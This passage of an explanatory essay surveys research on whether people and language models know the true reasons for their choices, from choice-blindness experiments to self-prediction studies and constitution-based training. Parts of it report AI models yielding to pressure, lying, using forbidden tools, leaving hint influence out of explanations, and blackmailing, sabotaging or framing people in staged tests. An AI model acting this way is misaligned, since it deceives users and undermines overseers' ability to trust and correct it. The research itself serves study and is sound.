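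Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that guided recall gives people access to the process by which they chose. The students did describe that process in much more detail, averaging about 2,900 words, compared with 208 in an ordinary explanation. One recalled imagining how a woman would react to a greeting. But a student needs only a memory of the face to detect a swap. She could correctly remember that the woman was smiling and still be wrong that she chose the photograph because of the smile. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped and could have unintentionally encouraged some students, although the researchers checked that the questions contained no hints about the faces.

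### Where the reasons come from

AI companies often train language models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in this task. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers. After four of their choices, Wu showed them the rejected answer on a new page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify selecting it.

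Participants objected to only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. This rate alone is not enough to conclude that people invented their reasons in the other 91% of cases. Wu also examined which answer each justification described.

| Content of the justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the selected answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer the person had really selected | 34.5% |
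| Reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

The 21% are the clearest cases of invented reasons. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as accurate for saying that this planet was the brightest object after the sun and moon.

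In more than a third of cases, however, people gave reasons that fitted the original answer, which they could no longer see. Raters could trace 111 justifications to a single answer, and 62% of those matched the original. These people still remembered something of what they had liked, even though they didn't object to the text on the screen. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. They may have noticed it at the time, or worked it out when the questionnaire made them think about it.

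Language models did the initial sorting, with manual checks, so the exact proportions could shift if people repeated it. A reason that fits the original answer may also be false. Someone could remember that the answer contained more detail about Columbus and give that as her reason, when she had chosen it because it was longer. The table shows which answer people were describing, but not whether they had correctly identified what made them choose it.

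Wu argues that the results cast doubt on the preferences used to train AI systems. He bases part of this argument on separate experiments in which he deliberately mislabelled training data. The swaps are weaker evidence, because participants recorded their preferences before the page changed. In ordinary training nobody swaps the answers, so those original preferences would go into the data. But the experiment gives companies a reason to be careful with written justifications they collect after people have chosen.

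### What a language model can look up

Companies also use language models in place of human judges. Wu tested fifteen models, all now well behind the strongest public ones. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

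The models usually caught the error because they could look up their first choice. A chatbot typically receives the conversation so far each time it replies, and here that text included its original choice and reasons. A person in the survey would have had the same advantage with a copy of her answers. Catching the error therefore doesn't show that a model has any other knowledge of what it preferred.

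To test how much the models relied on their written reasons, Wu had them first answer with only the letter of the option they chose. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its letter was still in the conversation. Six models still caught nearly every error, so the results do not show that models generally lose track of a choice without their written reasons.

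Deference affected the models much more. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received the correct version of this test, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Wu had just told these models what they chose, so they had not mistaken their earlier choice. A model that switches sides under pressure and produces new arguments is therefore not necessarily choice-blind.

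When a model accepts a false statement about its choice, its new reasons can contradict its old ones. DeepSeek-V3 first preferred answer B for trying to steer a conversation towards practical steps. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. Those cannot be the reasons it first chose B. But it also named A as its choice, so it may have reached a new verdict and defended it, as the woman in the survey may have done.

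Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, matched the human experiments more closely by altering the record of the model's choice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong one. Given a chance to change the answer, often along with advice from a fictional second model, Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time. When the conversation showed its real answer, it changed that only 8.8% of the time.

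Gemma did not need to remember its first answer, because it could work out again which number was even. A model cannot check its answer to a question of taste this way. If someone altered its record to show that it preferred one poem to another, it could compare the poems again, but a different verdict would not prove the record false.

A false record of the model's preferences might even make it favour the recorded preference. In a harder task about the latitudes of cities, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when Kumaran and colleagues hid its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when they showed it. This effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. They did not test whether a false record of Gemma's preferences would have a similar effect.

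### A secret choice that was never made

The people and models in these experiments had all made a first choice, but the models in one experiment in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) had not. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". Later, Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen.

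The way such a model writes explains why no choice existed. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A separate step then selects one, often at random according to those probabilities. Given the same text, the same model is in the same state.

The text up to and including "DONE" was identical in every run of the game and contained no chosen number, so the model couldn't have secretly chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. When asked, the model gave answers spread across the ten options. These differences arose only when the selection step picked an answer.

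In a comparison condition, the instructions stated that the secret choice was option 8, and both models later gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability. The models could therefore keep and report a secret choice when the text contained one. This makes it unlikely that, in the original runs, a model had settled on the same number every time and was bad at reporting it.

When the instructions did not state a choice, a model asked several times might answer 3, then 7, then 1. Earlier researchers had interpreted such changes as drift in the model's beliefs about its secret, but in this game the model had no secret. When the instructions supplied a choice, the changes almost vanished.

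Once an answer had appeared in the conversation, the models kept to it about 99% of the time. A model that happened to produce 7 would also explain why it had chosen 7, although nothing before that answer distinguished 7 as its choice. Any reason for having secretly chosen 7 at the start of the game therefore had to be invented. But when the instructions supplied both a choice and a reason for it, such as that the number was even, the models reported that reason.

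Shkolnikov's wording encouraged invention by requiring the answer to begin with "I chose index N because", which left the model little room to say that it had made no choice. A model allowed to write private notes before "DONE" could also choose a number and record it there. Most decisions that users ask about are different. If a model recommends a flat, for example, the descriptions of the flats affect its answer, and its later explanation may mention features that mattered. The experiment shows that a model can give a coherent reason that played no part in its choice, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

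### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers can test explanations of ordinary answers by introducing a cause they control, as Li and colleagues did by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Before special training, Qwen3-8B rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer.

A model that fails to mention a hint may still give reasons that affected its answer. Suppose it is given a hint pointing to A, answers A, and cites a fact about chemistry. If it would have answered B without the hint, its explanation has left out a cause. But the fact may have mattered too, since the model might have needed both the fact and the hint to settle on A. To show that the stated reason played no part, an experimenter would have to change the fact and find that the answer stayed the same.

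The students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment also failed to mention the memorised words, but the reasons they gave may have influenced their answers too. The participant who chose a blonde and then cited dark hair made a different kind of mistake, because her stated reason could not have produced her choice.

Li and colleagues asked Qwen directly about the hint. If Qwen predicted that its answer would stay the same without the hint and the answer then changed, it had made a false claim about the hint's effect rather than just leaving the hint out. But Qwen may have made an honest mistake about what it would do, so a wrong prediction is not clear evidence that it invented a reason.

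Shkolnikov cites 2023 studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues to support the point that a model's explanations do not give privileged access to the process behind its answers. Li and colleagues' later results complicate this, because Qwen, after training, explained its own answers better than another model could. Without such training, a model may leave out a hint, and the omission can mislead users even if every stated reason is true. Someone who hears only about the chemistry will expect the same answer tomorrow, when the hint may be gone or point to B.

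## Do a language model's stated values describe that model?

Users often want to know not just why a language model gave one answer, but also how it behaves in general, such as whether it puts honesty before helpfulness or how often it would abandon a correct answer because someone objected. Suppose a model predicts that it would give in more often on philosophy questions than on chemistry questions, and tests confirm this. The accurate prediction may not be evidence of self-knowledge, because nearly all AI assistants may give in more often on philosophy. Anyone who knew about that pattern could make the same prediction without knowing which model they were describing, and a language model could have learned it from its training text, which includes a great deal about AI assistants.

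Nisbett and Wilson raised this problem about people when they compared participants' explanations with observers' guesses. The problem may be worse for language models, because they resemble one another. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers had twenty leading models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and kinds of work, so a description of what AI models generally prefer would fit each one fairly well.

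Researchers can use a generic-subject control to test whether a model's accurate self-report is evidence of self-knowledge. They ask the model the same question about AI systems in general. If that answer predicts the model's behaviour as well as its answer about itself does, the self-report's accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge.

### How well stated values match choices

Many studies have compared models' statements with their choices without such a control. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles and several concrete scenarios to go with each. They asked each general question in ten different wordings and recorded how often the model favoured a principle. They then recorded how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. Their simplest measure of the gap is the difference between the two:

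D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in general)|

A model that endorsed a principle in nine of ten wordings but followed it in half the scenarios would have a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

In one scenario, GPT-4.1 played a man called Peter and preferred a very attractive woman to one who earned more. When it played a woman called Kate, it preferred a man who earned more to a very attractive one. Its explanation mentioned stability and compatibility but not gender, which was the only thing the researchers had changed.

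Some of the measured gap probably comes from the questions. The general question for this scenario was whether people put attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. A model can believe that they do without sharing that preference, and its choices for Kate may reflect its beliefs about women. In another scenario, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but would not have a car hit two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation from its principle, but the principle could have a limit that the general question did not cover.

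Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mind the Gap* how much the result depends on the answers models are allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They derived each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values in pairs in the abstract, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

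When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for LLaMA-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the models answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and dropped those answers from the ranking, because the stated ranking then used only comparisons in which the model had a clear preference. When the researchers also allowed these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

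Both formats have drawbacks. A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have, much as the student with no settled valuation of a mug still had to name a price. But dropping the undecided answers leaves out the cases where users might most want to know what the model will do. The revealed ranking can also change with the form of the answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the values of small open models from short decisions about everyday dilemmas, and again from the order of the arguments in longer answers. The two sets of values correlated only weakly, so there may be no single ranking for a stated value to match.

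Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran an experiment much like the renter's case. Language models from four families chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They also said which attribute mattered most to each choice. Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic model to each language model's choices on 400 problems, then tested it on 100 new ones. The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute the language model named was the one that contributed most according to the fitted weights.

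That second figure probably understates the reports' accuracy. Freedman and Toni identified the main attribute from the choice that the fitted weights predicted. When the prediction was wrong, the main attribute favoured the option that the language model had rejected, so a sensible report could not match it. If all the matches came from the 80.4% of cases with correct predictions, the models named the right attribute in about 76% of those. Many of the other mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed nearly equally. In a version of the comparison based on the actual choices, reports differed from the fitted weights in 42% of such cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated.

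Some of the reports were still wrong about what caused the model's choices. Fitted weights can also be wrong, so Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model named a different attribute from the one identified by the weights, and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute identified by the weights changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one named by the model changed it in 36.0%.

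Even the correct reports don't necessarily show self-knowledge. If a model named safety as its main reason for choosing a drug only because any sensible adviser would care most about safety, it would often be right.

### Taking the model out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) added the missing controls in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models. They ran each frontier model with and without a reasoning mode, in which it works through intermediate steps before answering, for a total of twelve entries.

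The nine evaluations measured how often a model did the following:

- gave up a correct answer when a user objected
- answered exam questions correctly
- picked an exam answer it believed was wrong because it earned more points
- treated applicants differently according to age, race or gender
- lied under pressure
- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- broke an airline's rules for a persistent customer
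- passed that customer on to a human
- took a seriously harmful action, such as blackmail, in a staged scenario

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to objections, for example, each condition is an academic subject. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject would score 0. As with people's reported weights, the correlation can be high even if every prediction is too low.

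The table gives the average correlations.

| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When a model was given only a description, its predictions about itself were almost unrelated to its behaviour. Seeing the exact items made them considerably more accurate, but answers about "capable AI agents in general" were then just as accurate. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance.

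The figure of 0.35 is a little unfair to the models, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and against that of each other model. The correlation was 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'. In the data they used to develop their methods, models' answers had seemed to fit their own behaviour better by a larger margin on two of the evaluations, but that larger margin disappeared in the final test.

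A model's general answers fit its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by only a similarly tiny margin. This suggests that models don't answer the general question by working out what they would do themselves, since such answers should fit their own behaviour clearly better. If models did answer that way, their general answers would contain self-knowledge, and the accuracy of those answers would not be evidence against it.

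Models also showed no advantage over an outside model in using their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates for some conditions and asked it to predict the rest, the predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the tested models, reached 0.28 with the same records. By contrast, Morris and colleagues found that people did better than observers who had the same record.

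These failures matter only if there was something about each model to know. To estimate this, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's rates with the average rates of the other models. If r is the correlation between them, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)²

With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is about 0.56. For exam accuracy, the share was only about 0.04 because models find the same subjects hard, so a model's failure to distinguish itself there means little. For breaking the airline's rules, it was about 0.97. Models differed greatly in that test but still predicted their own behavior poorly. They saw only the start of each conversation with the customer, though, and may have failed because long conversations are hard to predict.

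The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of 0.53. Self-predictions from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with the behaviour that this average did not explain. Some of this could be self-knowledge, but it could also be general knowledge about the test items that the average of this group of models did not capture.

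### Lower estimates for "you"

Models consistently made more favorable predictions about themselves than about AI in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had seen only a description predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI in general. When models saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. In the test with forbidden tools, every model working from a description predicted that it would never use one.

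Asking models about AI in general instead of about themselves removes most of their tendency to predict rates that are too low, but the individual predictions are no closer to the truth. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for general answers. The more flattering answer can also be more accurate. In the test that offered extra points for wrong answers, models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI in general were 31 points too high.

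The two questions also seem to produce different kinds of answer. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the final question to ask about AI. Blandfort and Pawar found that models often answered the question about "you" by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and the question about AI by estimating a frequency. The researchers wanted a descriptive account, but the models often gave something closer to a first-principles account. "I would not lie" is a bad forecast from a model that lies 30% of the time under pressure, though it may correctly state the standard its developers trained it to endorse. Nora's statement that she values generosity is ambiguous in the same way.

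### Stronger models and training on one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that frontier models' self-reports match their behaviour better than those of smaller models. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with the smaller models on the four evaluations that did not involve long tasks. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement. The comparison included only three frontier models, and developers have since released stronger ones.

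The reasoning mode made item-based predictions more accurate for two of the three frontier models, but their answers about AI in general improved too, so they seem to have become better at working out what an AI assistant would do with a given item. On some of the longer tasks, the safest frontier models never misbehaved, which left no variation to predict. They may have been that safe, or recognised that they were being tested.

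The researchers also tried to teach self-knowledge directly. They fine-tuned four models on their own records, with each example showing a group of questions and the percentage the model had answered "yes" to. They then tested whether each model could predict how strongly it leaned towards "yes" on kinds of question not included in the training. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

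But the training also changed how the models behaved, so a fine-tuned model's self-reports could partly describe how it behaved before training. The improvement also did not spread widely to the other evaluations. In the discrimination test, Gemma's self-reports became much more accurate, with the correlation rising by 0.41. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, even though those models had not changed, because Gemma's behaviour had become more typical and therefore easier to predict.

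### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence on the other side in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to answer questions about their own short responses. For example, a model might see an unfinished list of animals and have to give the second letter of the word it would write next, without writing the word. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new tasks.

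Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's responses correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. General ability cannot explain why each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at around 35%.

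In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if a model only repeats stored facts about itself, because those facts would have described the old behaviour.

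The ability was narrow, however. Before training, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. Even after training, they could not predict features of longer responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a hint or an objection would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time on these questions, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. These questions are much closer to what users want to know about a model's values than questions about the letters of animal names.

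Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could also describe broad tendencies they had learned through fine-tuning. They trained models to take gambles or write insecure computer code, for example, without telling them what the behaviour was. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open models. A model trained on risky choices correctly described its tendency in every test answer, and one trained to write insecure code correctly described its own in 85% of answers.

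Bozoukov and colleagues produced nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. A constant push towards risk might make a model take gambles and also answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the answer depending on any knowledge of the gambles. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is so similar to the choices in training that the model may simply be making another risky choice. The result for insecure code is harder to explain this way, because writing code and describing it are quite different tasks. The patterns for risk and insecure code were also almost unrelated, which suggests that the models had learned separate facts about themselves and had no general ability to observe their own behaviour.

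### Why the results differ

Predicting one response is a different task from predicting a rate. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training that Binder and colleagues had used, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the broader evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation but have not yet tested it. When a model reads a prompt, the calculations that would produce its response are already under way, so training only has to teach it to report something about the result. Nothing in those calculations represents how often it lies across hundreds of situations. Similarly, the renter may correctly predict her choice between two flats without knowing how often she has chosen the cheaper one.

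Whether a model can report a tendency also depends on where the tendency came from. Most AI assistants do not try to write insecure code, so a model that based its answer on how assistants generally behave would wrongly deny doing it. When a model trained to write such code reports that it does, its answer must draw on something it learned in training. The same is true of reports about random weights. The tendencies in *Strangers to Themselves* had mostly arisen in ordinary training and varied from one situation to another. A model might be able to report a strong, unusual tendency that researchers had recently trained into it, yet report these ordinary ones poorly.

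Finally, the studies used different controls. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and these ratings predicted which tasks they chose in separate sessions. But models tend to prefer similar tasks, so another model's ratings might have predicted the choices just as well. Self-ratings also don't always predict behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

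Comparing a model with another model is a stronger test, but only if the comparison is fair. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were, and a model that behaves like the target may predict it well just by consulting its own responses. When the paper controlled for similarity, it found no sign that models had special knowledge of their own judgments about grammar.

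Recent studies disagree about whether a model can explain or predict its own behavior better than another model can. Li and colleagues found that, after training, Qwen3-8B explained how hints affected its own answers much better than Llama-3.1-8B could. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained almost the same pair of models, mostly on ordinary user conversations, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. In that study, success depended at least as much on how capable the predicting model was as on whether it was predicting itself. The result evidently depends on the task, but nobody has yet shown which feature of the task matters.

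Researchers can test models by asking for facts about themselves that they could not infer from a general theory. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) does this and argues that models have privileged access to their own arbitrary preferences. But a model that can report an arbitrary preference may still be unable to say how often it would sacrifice honesty to please a user. To test that, researchers would need models that clearly differ in honesty, and would have to check whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit the other models' behaviour.

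## Can adopting a principle make the explanation true?

All of these tests compare a self-description with existing behaviour. But describing oneself can also change later behaviour, so an explanation that is wrong about past choices may become accurate about future ones.

Suppose a letting agent points out that the renter, who says light matters most to her, keeps turning down bright flats. The renter could correct her description, or she could decide that she has been choosing badly and light should count for as much as she said. If she remembers that decision at the next viewing, she may take a flat she would once have refused. If she keeps choosing this way, an observer who fits a model to her new choices will eventually find the weights she claimed, and her statement will then describe how she chooses.

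A partial change may not be enough to make her statement true. Let k be how far she moves from her old weights to her stated ones, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full adoption). Flat A is then worth 7.2 − 2k to her and flat B is worth 5.1 + 1.8k. She starts to prefer the bright flat B when k passes about 0.55, but light does not outweigh rent until k passes about 0.71. At k = 0.6 she chooses B even though rent still counts for more than light. An agent who saw only that choice might wrongly conclude that her statement had come true.

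The process can also stop early. She may have said what sounded sensible without committing herself to it, which Moran would call appraisal rather than deliberation. She may commit herself and still not act, like the employees who said they would soon save more and almost never did. Or she may apply her principle only where she thinks of it, choosing a bright flat and then a cheap, dark office. Even if she changes completely, her old choices stay as they were, so it can become true that light matters most to her, but not that it always has.

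The philosopher Baker argues that judging what one most wants can partly determine what one most wants. The judgment might do this by adding some motivation of its own. If the renter wants a bright flat and a cheap one almost equally, there may be little for her to discover about which she wants more. Concluding that she wants the bright one gives her a reason to plan around it and stop looking at the others, which may be enough to make that desire the stronger one. But if she wanted the cheap flat far more, the same conclusion would be a mistake. Adopting a self-description should therefore be most able to make it true when a person's desires are nearly balanced, which is also when past choices are the weakest evidence of which desire is stronger.

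### Adopting an answer one never gave

Someone who adopts a principle and then follows it may have been about to change anyway, so an experimenter has to assign the statement to show that it has an effect. Strandberg, Hall and other researchers at Lund University did this by extending their work on choice blindness. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people to mark on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools to the state. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person on a tablet. The software had moved two of those answers to the opposite side of the midpoint.

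Half of the participants only read each answer aloud and said what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that opinion. All participants could press a button to change an answer. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper, first a few minutes later and then after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

Participants accepted about half of the altered answers in both experiments. The table gives combined estimates from the two experiments of how far their later ratings of those proposals had moved towards the false answer.

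| Time since seeing the false answer | People who only read it aloud | People who also argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | About 20 points | About 30 points |
| About a week | About 10 points | About 20 points |

A week later, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the person's original opinion. The figures were 12% and 17% for answers that the software had not changed.

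People chose which alterations to accept, so the opinions behind the accepted ones may have been easier to change in the first place. A fairer test compares all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. By this comparison, the false record moved ratings by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by 5 to 7 points after a week, so the lasting change seems to be real. If correcting an answer cancelled the effect, ratings must have moved by roughly 9 to 15 points after a week where people accepted the alteration.

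The evidence that arguing increases the change is weaker. People who had to give reasons corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted one may have been unusually easy to persuade. When the researchers counted every altered answer, the group that argued had moved only about 3 points further, which could be chance. Longer discussion did not go with a larger shift among people who accepted an altered answer, but it did among people who corrected one. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that the people who made corrections had begun to justify the altered answer before they noticed it was wrong.

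The experiments also don't show that people had committed themselves to the new opinion. They may have been inferring their opinion from a false record, as Bem's theory predicts. Strandberg and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that people combine a memory of their original answer with the one they saw on the tablet. They accept that a sense of owning the opinion, or of having publicly defended it, could also have contributed. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, false feedback did change which faces people chose later, but participants in the political study only filled in surveys and didn't have to vote or give up money.

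Whatever the explanation, the process can entrench an error. Someone who opposed state control of schools may now support state control because she accepted a false record of her opinion. She will describe her present opinion correctly, and an observer who compares her explanation with what she says next week will count it as accurate, although it began as a mistake. Similarly, suppose a friend wrongly tells Nora that she refuses requests because she doesn't care about other people. If she accepts this and finds reasons to defend it, she may stop feeling the discomfort that could have led her to give. The friend's description would then have become true, and Nora would be worse for it.

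### Writing down the values a model should have

Developers of language models now use descriptions of this kind deliberately. They describe the model they want, train a model on the description, and hope that the description becomes accurate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and writes in the closing pages that it hopes Claude will recognise itself there.

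The document explains most of its rules. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself, and to act well where no rule applies. They also expect unexplained rules to generalise badly. In their example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This bad self-description, learned from a narrow rule, could then affect its other conduct.

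Askell and Carlsmith hope Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses its core values after examining them, and they ask to hear about any disagreement. They want this partly because they think values imposed from outside can give way under pressure. They admit that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. If it doesn't, they suggest, Claude can still treat safety and ethics as ideals to strive for, and its commitment to them may be partly a matter of "choice and self-interpretation".

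This resembles the renter's decision to give light more weight. It also means a user can't tell whether a model that says "I value honesty" is predicting its behavior or only stating an ideal.

Asking a model whether it endorses the document doesn't resolve this. A set of notes also called *Claude's Constitution* describes a test in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave four Claude models the full document and asked each 25 times whether it endorsed it. Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the document in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. A model trained on the document could agree with it without examining its reasons. The differences between models show that agreement isn't automatic, but not which model behaves most as the document describes.

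OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says it did this because models increasingly need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. It is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully meet the new description and that it wanted them to internalise the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters.

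Examples can undermine this aim if they are too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples are overdetermined, meaning several considerations support the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. They are also poor tests, for the same reason that flats A and B could not show whether the renter used weights or took the lowest rent.

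### Training on reasons and training on actions

Anthropic has tested whether teaching a model reasons changes what it does in new situations (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The researchers used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of runs. They then trained copies of it on different sets of text.

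| Further training | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI acts well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

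The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The AI in both sets of training examples refused to do the harmful thing, so the examples differed mainly in how it explained itself. The researchers produced the better explanations by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, then removing them before training. Learning to give these explanations changed the model's actions far more than learning the actions alone.

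The advice examples go further, because the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on about 3 million tokens of these examples achieved a similar result to training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

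These results are good evidence that such training does more than teach a model what to say, but weaker evidence that the model acts for the reasons it learned to state. The rewritten advice may have differed in its conclusions as well as its reasons. It may also have made the model more careful in general, which could have produced both the good behaviour and the good explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits also improved behaviour across different domains and tests, so teaching reasons is not the only way to improve behaviour in new situations.

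Kutasov and colleagues checked more directly whether models were reciting. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the rate of blackmail in one set of tests fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions in line with it and to blackmail less. They conclude that the models partly internalised the content. But the models had received different amounts of this training, and more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

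Other results from the same work indicate that a model can learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for better responses, improved recall of the constitution without improving scores on open-ended questions, and the researchers don't fully understand why. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

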